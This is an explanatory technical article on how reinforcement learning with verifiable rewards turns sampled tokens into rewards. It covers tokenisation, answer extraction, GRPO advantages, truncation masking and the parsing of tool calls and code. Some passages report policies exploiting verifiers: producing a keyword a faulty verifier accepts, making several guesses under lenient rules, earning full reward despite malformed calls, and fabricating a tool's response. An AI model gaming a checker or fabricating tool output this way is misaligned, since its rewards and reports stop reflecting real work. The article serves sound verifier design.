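# Tokenisation, output parsing and verifier reward in reinforcement learning for language models

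## How a sampled completion becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, typically mathematics problems with a known final answer and programming problems with tests. The model attempts a problem several times, the program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models after pretraining. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced the learned model of human preferences that supplies the reward with a checking function. The function gives a fixed positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise.

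The policy is the model being trained. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task, including any tool use, and the completion is the part of the rollout that the policy generated. The verifier is the program, or sometimes a second model, that turns a completion into a reward, usually by comparing it with a stored reference answer. The policy's inputs and outputs are integers from a fixed list, but the verifier works on text. The training algorithm then uses the integers again.

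### Tokens and subword vocabularies

The integers are IDs for tokens, which are pieces of text such as a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. A tokeniser encodes text into token IDs and decodes token IDs into text, using a vocabulary fixed before the model's training starts.

Most current vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* so that translation systems could handle words absent from their training data. BPE starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. In the paper's toy example, the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and the symbols produced by the first merges include "low" and a word-final "er".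 BPE can then split "lower", which is not among the training words, into those two symbols. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, so the builder sets its size by choosing when to stop.

Most language models now use tokenisers that start from bytes instead of characters, so the 256 single-byte tokens can encode any string. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which much of the research on RLVR uses, have 151,643 regular tokens according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), plus 22 control tokens for purposes such as tool use. The newer Qwen3.8 has a vocabulary of 248,077 tokens. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured 4.43 bytes per token with that vocabulary on English web text and 3.28 on mathematical text. Part of the difference arises because Qwen tokenisers split every number into single digits, so "72" is two tokens. The Llama 3.1 tokeniser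 groups digits in threes from the left, so it cuts 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0".

A merge adds a longer token to the vocabulary and keeps the shorter ones, so one string can have several token sequences. In the Qwen2.5 vocabulary, for example, the single token "The" and the pair "T" and "he" decode to the same three letters (Dong and Qin, 2026, *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*). The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the string. Using the Llama 2 vocabulary, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*) found 52 sequences for the word "Tokens" and more than 10^267 for their paper's abstract.

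An encoder applies its merges in a fixed order, so it always returns the same one of these sequences, called the canonical encoding. A policy can produce the others because it samples one token at a time. It can draw "T" followed by "he", for example, though this is usually improbable. Geh and colleagues found that the canonical encoding held nearly all the probability for short English strings. In text that the models generated freely, however, the share of canonical sequences fell as the text grew longer, and most of the exceptions were code or languages other than English. The canonical encoding can also be improbable for a single word. For "Hypnopaturist", it held 0.04% of the probability, while a non-canonical split held 99.5%.

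### One answer on its way to a reward

For example, suppose a model is given the problem "A tray holds 6 eggs. How many eggs are in 12 trays?", which has the reference answer 72. The model multiplies 12 by 6 and ends its completion with "The answer is 72."

A language model produces a completion one token at a time. The network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the sequence. This repeats until the sampler draws the end token or the completion reaches a length limit. In a Qwen model, the answer 72 takes two draws, "7" and then "2". The sampler records the exact ID and probability of each token drawn. The length limit can cut off a completion before any answer appears. The *Tulu 3* recipe gives 10 points for a correct answer and subtracts 10 when the end token is missing.

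Decoding joins the tokens into a string, which keeps all the characters but loses the boundaries between tokens. If two completions differ only in that one starts with the token "The" and the other with the tokens "T" and "he", they decode to the same text, and no later step can recover from the text alone which one the policy sampled.

The next step is extraction, which finds the part of the completion that counts as the answer. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* takes the last number in the completion, which here is 72. Extraction discards the reasoning, including any evidence of whether the policy calculated or guessed. It also relies on the answer being the last number, so if the completion had ended "The answer is 72, or 6 dozen", the same rule would have returned 6.

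Normalisation rewrites the extracted string into a standard form. It may trim spaces, remove a final full stop, or turn "72.0" into "72". The step deliberately discards differences that the programmer has judged not to affect the meaning. A rule that removes too little leaves "72." unequal to "72", while one that removes too much, such as units, makes 72 centimetres equal to 72 metres.

The reference answer is used only at the comparison step. The verifier may test for identical strings, for numbers within a tolerance, or for algebraic equality using a symbolic mathematics package, and this choice strongly affects which answers are accepted. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and gave them to four widely used verifier configurations. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and adding a full stop at the end could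 be enough to make a verifier reject an answer it had accepted.

The training code then converts the verifier's verdict into a reward, usually 1 or 0. A wrong answer, an empty completion and a correct answer in notation the code doesn't recognise all receive 0. A parser crash may also receive 0, depending on how the code handles exceptions. The trainer cannot distinguish between these cases because it receives the same reward for each.

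### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem every attempt may earn it. Older algorithms train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with something cheaper, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO): sample several completions for the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* still took its rewards from a learned model, but the arithmetic is the same when a verifier supplies them. With r for the reward of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation taken over its group, the advantage is

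A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The advantage measures a completion's reward relative to the other attempts at the same problem, so the absolute level of reward doesn't matter. A reward of 10 for a correct answer gives the same advantages as a reward of 1. If all rewards in a group are equal, every r − mean is zero and the group contributes no gradient from its rewards, whether the policy solved the problem every time or never. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

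The last step, the update, operates on tokens again. GRPO assigns the completion's advantage, A, to every token in it. If A is positive, the trainer changes the model's weights to make these tokens more probable in their contexts; if A is negative, it makes them less probable. (The full objective multiplies A by the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time, clips that ratio to keep steps small, and penalises distance from a reference model.) Credit assignment is very coarse, since the "7", the "2", the full stop and each word of the derivation all get the same advantage.

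Suppose the policy samples 8 rollouts and 4 are correct. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If the verifier rejects one of the correct rollouts because of its format, the mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484. The rejected rollout now has an advantage of −0.375 / 0.484, about −0.77, and the three correct ones that passed have 0.625 / 0.484, about +1.29. The update makes the rejected rollout less probable, including its sound reasoning and correct answer. It also pushes the four wrong rollouts down less, because their advantage is now −0.77 instead of −1.

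Write p for the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. An accepted rollout then has the advantage √((1 − p)/p) and a rejected one −√(p/(1 − p)), so the cost of a single error depends on how the rest of the group did:

| Group of 8 rollouts | Accepted | Advantage of accepted | Advantage of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, no error | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 correct, one of them rejected | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
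| 4 correct, one wrong answer accepted | 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 8 correct, one of them rejected | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 1 correct, and rejected | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 correct, one wrong answer accepted | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The group with 8 correct answers should produce no update from its rewards. If the verifier mistakenly rejects one of them, the update pushes against that completion more strongly than against any other correct completion in the table. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one completion on a problem that the policy cannot solve, the update reinforces only that wrong completion.

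These figures use the population standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which kind it uses, and code that divides by n − 1 instead of n shrinks them all by about 6%. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so −0.77 and +1.29 become −0.375 and +0.625, with the signs unchanged.

### Kinds of verifier error

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Their rates are shares of all correct answers and all wrong answers, respectively. Both rates depend on what the designer counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as the right number, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive.

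*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier V as a function that takes a query x and an output y and returns a reward V(x, y). It also defines a hypothetical error-free verifier V*. Training maximises the average of V over the policy's outputs. The average of V* over those outputs is the oracle reward, which measures what the policy has actually learned. Outside controlled experiments, V* often takes too many resources to run or is impossible to build.

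They also separate random from systematic errors. An error is random if, given whether the answer is truly correct, it does not depend on the query or the output. For example, a verifier might flip one correct verdict in five, regardless of the completion. Its error rates stay constant through training. A systematic error depends on some property of the query or the output. One of their test verifiers rejects correct answers that contain the LaTeX code for opening a displayed formula, and another accepts any output that contains a certain keyword. These error rates can change during training because the policy can learn to avoid the formula code or produce the keyword.

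Random and systematic verifier errors look alike within a single group, as in the table above, but their effects differ over thousands of groups. Random rejections fall on every style of answer, so they don't consistently penalise any one style. A verifier that wrongly rejects answers with a trailing full stop penalises the same habit each time, until the policy drops it. When Egashira and colleagues trained with format-based false negatives of this sort, learning was only delayed, much as it was under random errors, but the systematic false positives they tested made learning stall early or collapse. Real errors also tend to cluster. One study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures across eight rollouts for the same prompt, though the prompt's difficulty may account for part of it.

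### Equal answers, equal text

The errors described so far all arise between the decoded string and the reward. For example, two completions give the same answer, one as "1/2" and the other as "0.5", but the verifier rewards only one of them. Fixing these errors means changing how answers are extracted, normalised and compared.

Converting text back into tokens can also distort training, even when every reward is correct. Suppose the policy sampled "T" and then "he", the answer was correct, and the advantage is +1. A trainer that kept the sampled IDs raises the probability of "T" at that position and of "he" after it. A trainer that received only the text must encode it again, which produces the canonical token "The", and it raises the probability of that token instead. Because the probabilities at a position sum to one, the direct effect is to lower the probability of the alternatives, including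 the "T" that the policy sampled. This is one form of retokenisation drift, the difference between the tokens a policy sampled and those its trainer uses, and improving the verifier cannot remove it.

Some evidence suggests that the damage may be slight. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave instruction-tuned models prompts in randomly chosen non-canonical encodings. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance, while OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a weaker model, kept 73.1%. But those experiments changed the input to models that had already been trained. Dong and Qin object that such tolerance does not imply that a training update stays the same when its tokens change, since the update depends on the probability of each token in the sequence.

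## Decoding a completion and parsing tool calls and code

Two completions with the same text usually get the same reward, because most verifiers compare strings. Their rewards can differ when the scoring code counts tokens or looks for a particular token ID.

### Rewards that depend on token counts and IDs

A length limit is the most common exception. The sampler stops after a fixed number of tokens, so the same limit allows less mathematics than English prose. Two encodings of the same text can also differ in length, so a policy that splits words into unusual pieces may hit the limit before it writes the answer, even though the canonical encoding would have fitted. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) treats truncation as a special case of a length reward, so on this view any trainer with a length limit already penalises length. A completion within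 the limit keeps its correctness reward, and a longer one gets zero.

Some trainers add an explicit one. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source reinforcement learning system, adds a "soft overlong punishment" to the correctness reward. The penalty is zero for most lengths and then grows across a window just below the maximum. With |y| for the number of tokens in the completion, L_max for the maximum length and L_cache for the width of the window, the penalty inside the window is

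penalty = ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) / L_cache

and beyond L_max it stays at −1. The training library TRL includes a function for this formula. A copy of its documentation on Mintlify shows that the function takes lists of completion token IDs, so it counts tokens and ignores the text.

For example, let L_max be 1,000 and L_cache be 200, so the penalty starts above 800 tokens. A correct completion takes 860 tokens in its canonical encoding. Its penalty is −60/200 = −0.3, which added to the reward of 1 for correctness gives a total of 0.7. In another rollout, the policy samples the same text but splits 40 single-token words into two tokens each, such as "The" into "T" and "he". This completion has 900 tokens, so its penalty is −0.5 and its total reward is 0.5.

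If a group contains seven of the 860-token completions and one of the 900-token ones, the mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.066. The advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if the verifier had rejected one of eight correct answers. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap, so in this group a single extra token would have the same effect as forty. Real groups vary in length and correctness, so a few extra tokens matter much less. The penalty is defensible as a way to save computation, since the longer encoding took more steps to generate, but it is a poor measure of concise writing.

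Other checks look for one token by its ID. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tests for truncation this way, counting a completion as finished if it contains the end-of-sequence token. The blog post *Enforcing a Thinking Budget During GRPO in verl*, by giyushino, describes a similar check in a modified version of verl, a training framework. The code generates n tokens and searches their IDs for the token that closes the model's reasoning. If that token is missing, the code appends it and generates up to m more tokens for the answer.

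Such a search can miss a tag that appears in the text. A control token is a single vocabulary entry, but the policy can also write the tag with ordinary tokens, which decode to the same text. An answer in *Specifying special tokens*, a thread on the forum of the model-serving software vLLM, reports this behaviour in Qwen3 models whose tokeniser configuration did not register the tags properly.

A parser that works on text accepts both versions. The code in the blog post would miss the spelled-out tag, append a second one and grant a full new budget for the answer. The end-of-turn token can cause a bigger problem. If the policy spells out the marker, a sampler that halts only on the token's ID will continue, and the policy may write the user's next message. The decoded text then contains what looks like a finished turn, followed by more text. A text-based answer parser might accept the answer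 while the ID-based test marks the same completion as truncated.

### Decoding settings

Most decoders have an option to skip special tokens, which conveniently removes end markers and padding. *How to understand the special tokens?*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, explains that this option removes every token flagged as "special" in the vocabulary. In the Qwen vocabulary listed there, the tags around reasoning and around tool responses are not flagged, so the decoder keeps them. Some other models flag their tool-call tags. vLLM's *hermes tool parser* therefore turns the option off whenever a request allows tool use, and a comment in the code warns that skipping the tags "breaks tool calling". A verifier that decodes the token IDs separately does not get this protection. If it skips special tokens and the tool-call tags are flagged, the parser receives only the JSON without its tags,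 even when the policy wrote the call correctly.

If the decoder keeps special tokens, the end marker stays in the text, so an answer of "72" followed by the marker does not match the string "72". The reward function in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.gsm8k* strips the marker and then parses the completion as XML, with one tag for reasoning and another for the answer. XML does not allow a bare "<" in text. If the reasoning contains "x < 5", parsing fails and the function substitutes an empty answer, so a correct 72 in the right tag receives 10 points for layout instead of 100. Every completion receives those 10 points, even if it fails to parse, so they cancel out of a group-relative advantage.

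Some tokenisers also tidy spaces when they decode, for example by removing a space before a comma or an exclamation mark. This improves prose but can break code. A program written to print "Hello !" would print "Hello!" after decoding and fail a test that requires the space.

A stop string is text that ends generation when it appears, and many servers cut it from the text they return. Agent developers may use the closing tag of a tool call as a stop string, since the model should then wait for the tool. If the server cuts that tag, the parser receives an opening tag with no closing tag. The vLLM parser accepts this, because its search pattern can also match from the opening tag to the end of the output. A parser that requires both tags would reject every such call. The scoring code can restore the missing tag if the server reports why generation ended. According to *How can I determine which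 specific stop token triggered the termination?*, vLLM records the matching stop string or token in the stop_reason field.

Stop strings also keep the model from writing the tool's part of the conversation. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, cites an issue report about a model that continued past the stop string "Observation:" and fabricated the tool's response. A verifier could not distinguish this response from a real one using the decoded text alone.

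With a byte-level vocabulary, the length limit can also split a character. For example, "√" takes three bytes. If the policy samples them as separate tokens and the limit falls after the second, the decoder typically prints a replacement symbol. This rarely affects the reward, because a completion cut off there seldom contains a final answer. The error matters more in code that decodes tokens one at a time and joins the strings, because it can damage characters in the middle of a complete answer.

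### Penalising or masking truncated completions

A truncated completion usually has no answer to extract and gets zero or a negative reward, even if its reasoning was sound. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, describes these completions as falsely labelled negatives and says the problem is worst early in training. The alternative is to mask them by leaving their tokens out of the loss. In the *DAPO* experiments, training became much more stable with masking, and accuracy improved on AIME, a US mathematics competition.

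The trainer can mask truncated completions before or after it computes the group's mean reward. Suppose a group has 3 correct completions, 3 that finish with a wrong answer and 2 that are truncated at the limit. If the truncated completions count as zeros, the mean is 0.375, and the advantages are +1.29 for each correct completion and −0.77 for each of the other five. Masking the two truncated completions after this calculation leaves the other six advantages unchanged, so the positive advantages outweigh the negative ones in total. Masking them beforehand gives a mean of 0.5 over six completions, with advantages of +1 and −1.

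The evidence on whether to mask truncated completions is mixed. In the first training stage described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), overall accuracy rose while accuracy among finished completions fell sharply for about 100 steps. The early gain therefore came from the model finishing more often, not from solving problems better. Masking truncated completions before computing the mean removed this decline, and accuracy among finished completions kept rising. The report still favours penalising truncated completions, because this reduced token use and did not stop the model from improving later under longer limits.

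*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested masking across several training stages with increasing token limits. Masking helped stabilise training, but training without it did better in the final stage, which had a 32K limit. The paper also points out that Skywork's finding of no clear benefit came only from a stage with an 8K limit. One plausible explanation for the change at 32K is that a short limit cuts off many sound attempts, while completions that reach a long limit are more often stuck and so usually deserve the penalty.

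Neither option works well if most completions hit the limit. *DLER* (2025), a study of length penalties, found that at the start of training nearly half of all prompts had zero reward on all 16 rollouts, partly because of truncation. Such groups contribute no gradient. Masking leaves truncated completions out of the update, so little remains to learn from if most are truncated. It also removes pressure to stop, since a wrong answer that finishes gets a negative advantage while one that runs past the limit gets none. It makes sense to log the share of truncated completions first, and to raise the limit if that share is large.

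Some training methods penalise truncation deliberately, to shorten the model's reasoning. ThinkPrune, which *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* reviews, gives zero reward to completions over the limit and lowers the limit from 4,096 tokens to 3,072 and then 2,048.

### From text to an executed tool call

Parsing a tool call affects both the rollout and its reward, because the result determines what the policy responds to next. Suppose the policy has a calculator for the egg problem from the previous section. It writes the JSON object `{"name": "multiply", "arguments": {"a": 12, "b": 6}}` between an opening tag and a closing tag.

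The vLLM parser first looks for the opening tag. If the tag is missing, the parser returns the whole output as ordinary text. Otherwise it passes the string between the tags to a JSON parser and takes the name and arguments from the resulting object. If any step fails, it returns the whole output as ordinary text, so a reply with one valid call and one malformed call produces no calls. The same happens if the policy mentions the opening tag in its prose before making a proper call, because the parser starts at the first tag and tries to read the prose as JSON. Many agent programs treat a reply without tool calls as the final answer, so a missing bracket can end the rollout and send the verifier a string of broken JSON to grade.

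A tool call can be valid JSON and still be invalid. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes interface validity from execution validity. Interface validity means that a call's arguments match the tool's schema, which lists the required fields, their types and their permitted values. Execution validity depends on the state of the environment, such as whether a file exists. For example, the arguments `{"a": "twelve", "b": 6}` fail the schema check if the tool requires numbers, while a well-formed request to open a deleted file passes the schema check but fails during execution.

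The reward should distinguish the policy's errors from failures it didn't cause. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents in synthetic environments, gives −1 for a format error, such as an invented tool name or arguments that violate the schema, and 0 if the server times out or fails internally. Giving −1 in both cases would teach the policy to avoid slow tools. *ToolRLA* (2026) goes further and distinguishes between types of policy error. A wrong tool name reduces the correctness part of the reward to zero, while malformed parameters still earn partial credit.

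### What to do with a malformed call

One option is to return an error message and let the policy try again. For training, the documentation for Strands Agents' *vLLM* integration recommends specific messages that are the same each time a mistake recurs. If the policy calls a tool that does not exist, the error lists the permitted tools, and if it omits an argument, the error names the argument. The policy can use this information only if the message reaches it. *AgentRobustBench* cites an issue report about an agent program that dropped JSON parsing errors from the conversation history, after which the model repeated the same call indefinitely.

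If the reward doesn't penalise parsing errors, training can reinforce them. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on several kinds of agent task at once. A language model graded the office-automation tasks, and the reward on them repeatedly collapsed. At step 93, one rollout earned the full reward of 1.0 although the parser had rejected the policy's output 90 times in 144 turns. All the tokens in a rollout share its advantage, so a high reward also makes the malformed calls more probable. By step 95, all 256 office-automation rollouts used for training contained rejections, which affected 94.3% of turns.

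Error messages did not reliably help the policy correct malformed calls. In one rollout, the policy wrote "param" where the format required "parameter", and the parser returned an error stating that only complete parameter blocks were allowed. The policy then wrote out the correct format in prose, but the parser rejected that too because a tag was outside a complete call. The rollout ended with 65 rejections in 130 turns and a reward of zero.

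Zhang and colleagues tried several repairs in turn:

- After the collapse at step 97, they restarted from step 70 and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each format error. Performance deteriorated again at step 146.
- They restarted from step 130, halved the token budget to 64K and cut the maximum number of turns from 150 to 50. The reward collapsed at step 187.
- They restarted from step 170 and ended a rollout with zero reward at its first malformed call. Training then stayed stable through step 270.

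Each repair was added on top of the earlier ones, so it is unclear whether ending the rollout would have been enough by itself. Tool-use failures also appeared in a separate experiment when batches alternated between tasks instead of mixing them, which suggests that weak penalties were only part of the cause.

Ending the episode at a malformed call strongly encourages valid calls, but the policy gets no practice in recovering from errors. An early policy that makes many mistakes may also never complete a task, and so receive only zero rewards. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, found that the lack of practice mattered little in their setting. They trained a 7-billion-parameter web research agent whose episodes ended at the first malformed call. At test time, they instead repaired broken JSON automatically and returned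 an error message if the repair failed. The average reward on 1,176 questions rose from 0.6986 to 0.7107. Using the same repairs and error messages during training brought no meaningful improvement.

This result favours being strict in training and tolerant in use, though it comes from one model with two tools. *ToolRLA* instead prepares its policy for errors by including demonstrations of recovery, which make up about 5% of its supervised training examples. A middle course is to give zero reward without ending the episode. The policy can then continue after a mistake, but nothing it does in later turns can raise the reward.

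Silent repair raises the early success rate because the program fixes the call and executes it as though the policy had written it correctly. It also removes any incentive to learn the correct syntax, so the policy may fail under a stricter parser after deployment. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that later turns may contain the repaired call instead of the text that the policy sampled.

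A designer can also prevent malformed calls by restricting the sampler to tokens that a grammar permits, but this can cause other failures. *tool_choice*, a user report about GLM-5.2 on vLLM, describes requests that crashed or hung when the server forced the model to call a tool. The user suspected that the grammar did not account for a special token used in reasoning. The report concerns ordinary serving, but a rollout server with the same configuration could hang in the same way.

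### Lenient JSON parsers

A parser can fairly safely accept malformed text that has only one plausible meaning. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains tool-using models without human-written data, accepts JSON inside a code fence and Python-style dictionaries with single quotes. But it gives zero to placeholders such as `[...]`. Three dots are a legal value in Python, so a parser for Python literals can accept an argument that the policy never filled in.

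JSON parsers can handle duplicate keys differently. Given `{"to": "ann", "to": "bob"}`, Python's standard JSON parser raises no error and keeps the last value, so an email tool would write to Bob. Another parser may keep the first. If the verifier and the tool use different parsers, the verifier can reward a message to Ann while the tool sends one to Bob.

If a checker ignores extra fields that the tool acts on, it can accept a call that does something different from the reference. For example, a checker that looks only for the required recipient and subject will accept an email call that also contains `"cc": "all-staff"`, which copies the email to all staff.

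Extracting JSON from prose is risky because a reply can mention a call without making it, as in "I could use `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "eggs"}}`, but no search is needed." A parser that extracts the first JSON object will run the search or give credit for it. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives zero reward if there is any text around the call, but that rule also penalises a policy for explaining its reasoning first. With delimiters, the parser can ignore prose outside the tags and still require a single exact JSON object inside them.

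In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built a deliberately lenient checker with all three faults, and it accepted most of the wrong calls in the tests. The stricter version rejects duplicate keys, unexpected fields and anything other than an exact JSON object, and compares the tool name and argument values with the reference.

The same software can parse one call in two ways. When vLLM returns a complete reply, its Hermes parser loads the JSON object and looks up its "name" key. When vLLM streams the reply, the parser searches the text for the first field called "name". For `{"arguments": {"name": "Ann"}, "name": "send_email"}`, the first method finds the tool send_email and the second finds a tool called Ann. The call is valid because key order has no meaning in JSON. A policy that learned to write its calls in this order would work in training with complete replies but fail in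 a product that streams them.

### Choosing a program from several code blocks

On programming tasks, the parser has to find the program before the tests can run. Replies often contain more than one block of code. For example, a policy must write a function called median. Its reply contains a first draft that forgets to sort the list, then a corrected function, and finally a one-line example that calls it. The policy has solved the task, but the reward depends on the extraction rule:

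| Rule | What the tests run | Result here | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | The faulty draft | Fail | Penalises corrections |
| Last block | The example call | Fail, function missing | Penalises usage examples |
| Longest block | Whichever version is longer | Uncertain | Rewards padding |
| All blocks joined | Both versions and the example | Pass | One shell command breaks the program |
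| Any block that passes | Each block in turn | Pass | Allows several guesses |
| Last block that defines median | The corrected function | Pass | Needs the function name |

Joining the blocks works here because Python uses the latest definition of a function. If the policy adds a block with a terminal install command, the joined text is no longer valid Python, so even a correct function fails. Accepting any block that passes avoids this, but a policy can then write five different functions and earn the reward if one is right.

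The last rule fits this task best. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to building verifiers, likewise advises using the last marked answer so that intermediate work is not graded as the answer. A simpler solution is to ask for exactly one final code block and state in the prompt which block the tests will run. The policy can then follow the rule from the start instead of learning it through failed rollouts.

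The parser can also misjudge where a code block ends. Code fences usually consist of three backticks, so a program that contains three backticks in a string or comment can appear to end early. A length limit can also cut off the closing fence. If the parser accepts an unclosed block, it may run an incomplete program, and if it doesn't, it may fall back to an earlier draft. In both cases the tests fail in a way that looks like a programming error. NVIDIA recommends keeping extraction separate from comparison and returning the extracted answer with a flag for whether extraction succeeded. If the answer and flag are both logged, a developer can tell a faulty program from a correct one that the parser truncated.

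## Extracting the final answer

Code usually comes in fences, but the answer to a mathematics problem can appear anywhere in a completion. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils there are in 12 boxes of 6, and the policy writes "There are 12 boxes of 6, so `\boxed{72}` pencils, which is 6 dozen". The LaTeX command `\boxed{}` draws a frame around its contents, and mathematics datasets often use it to mark the final answer. The usual extraction rules return four different results for this one sentence:

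| Rule | Returns | Correct answers it loses | Wrong answers it lets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number after "####" | Nothing | Any answer without the marker | "#### 72/5", read as 72 |
| Text after the first "Answer:" | Nothing | Answers in a box or in prose | A right answer that the policy later withdraws |
| First pair of answer tags | Nothing | Untagged answers, corrections in a second pair | A right draft, changed in a second pair |
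| Last box | 72 | Answers in prose, answers followed by another box | A right box that the closing sentence contradicts |
| First number | 12 | Nearly every answer that follows some working | Any completion that happens to open with the right number |
| Last number | 6 | Answers followed by a check or a conversion | "The total is 70, not 72" |
| Last box, or else the last number | 72 | Unboxed answers followed by another number | "The total is 70, not 72" |

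The policy solved the problem, but only the two rules that look for a box give it a reward.

### Markers and tags

The solutions supplied with GSM8K end with "####" and a number, so many scorers require the same marker. In strict mode, the GSM8K scorer in XTuner, an open-source training toolkit, searches for "####" followed by a space and a run of digits, full stops or commas. It takes the last match, removes the commas and checks whether the resulting string exactly matches the reference.

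This pattern causes several errors. "#### 72." fails because the full stop stays in the extracted answer. "#### $72" fails because the pattern does not allow a dollar sign, although the next line of code removes dollar signs. "#### 72/5" passes as 72 because the match stops at the slash.

The scorer searches only the last 300 characters of the completion. According to a comment in the code, this is because pattern matching can be slow on long strings, and the limit is "a safe approximation for 300 tokens". But 300 characters are only about 70 to 90 tokens at the 3.3 to 4.4 bytes per token measured for the Qwen3.8 vocabulary. The limit is harmless if the policy stops after its answer, but if the policy writes "#### 72" and then checks the result in a long paragraph, the scorer misses the marker and the reward is zero.

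The other common marker is an "Answer:" line. For multiple-choice questions, NVIDIA gives a pattern that finds the word "answer", a colon and a single letter, in upper or lower case. It matches "Answer: a rectangle" as option A. It also misses the answer if the policy puts the label in bold, because Markdown places asterisks between the colon and the letter. The example takes the first match, so it suits only prompts that produce a single "Answer:" line. For mathematics, the same guide recommends using the last marker instead.

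Tags mark both ends of the answer, so it can contain several words or a formula. The scorer in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* extracts the text between the first opening answer tag and the next closing one. It gives 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in tags and zero if it finds no tagged answer. The pencil completion therefore gets a lower reward than a tagged guess of 5.

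A scorer that takes the first pair of tags can also extract the wrong text. Many prompts show the required layout with a sample pair, and if the scorer receives the prompt together with the completion, it will extract the sample. As with tool calls, extraction also fails if the reasoning mentions the opening tag, because the extracted text starts there.

### Boxes and nested braces

A boxed answer can contain braces, so the extractor has to find the brace that closes the box. In `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, a pattern that stops at the first closing brace returns `\frac{1`. NVIDIA's function finds the last `\boxed{`, starts with a depth of 1, then adds 1 for every opening brace and subtracts 1 for every closing brace. It returns everything before the brace that brings the depth to 0. In this example, the depth goes 2, 1, 2, 1, 0.

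Counting braces works for ordinary fractions and roots, but the function also counts braces that LaTeX prints as symbols. A definition by cases often has a large left brace and no right one. Unless a stray closing brace follows, the depth then never returns to zero and the function returns nothing. It also returns nothing when a completion reaches the length limit inside its last box, even if an earlier box was complete.

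Some completions contain several boxes. If the reference answer to x² = 4 is "2, −2" and the policy boxes each root separately, the last-box rule extracts only −2. The first-box rule would extract only 2, and it would also pick up intermediate results. Accepting a match in any box would let the policy make several guesses, as with code blocks. It is simpler to ask in the prompt for one box that contains the whole answer.

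A policy may also continue reasoning after it states its answer. Suppose the correct answer is 72, and the policy writes `\boxed{72}`, divides 72 by 6 to check, and boxes the resulting 12. The last-box rule extracts 12, so the verifier rejects a correct solution. If the policy instead boxes 72 and then writes "but two boxes are empty, so the answer is 60", the rule extracts 72 and the verifier accepts it, even though the policy's final answer is 60. Taking the first box would fix the first error but not the second.

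Which text the verifier searches also matters. One of NVIDIA's verifiers looks for the last box in both the policy's final response and the output of its tools, so a program that prints a box can supply the answer. The designer may want this for a calculator, but it is dangerous for a tool that retrieves web pages.

### Answers in prose and ordered fallbacks

XTuner's flexible mode takes the last number in a completion as the answer. This is often correct and doesn't require the policy to follow an answer format. The mode uses a pattern that matches any run of digits, full stops and commas, and it has the same problem with a final full stop as the strict mode. If a completion ends with "72 pencils, as required", the last match is the comma, and the code returns it as the answer because it excludes only empty strings and single full stops. The flexible mode also keeps the comma in "1,072",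 which the strict mode removes.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined nine extractors from public code and found a similar fault in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program. Its flexible GSM8K rule returned bare punctuation for about 1% of responses that contained no digit. When they found no answer, some extractors returned nothing, others returned an empty string, and Open-Reasoner-Zero's box reader, when applied to a whole response, returned all of it.

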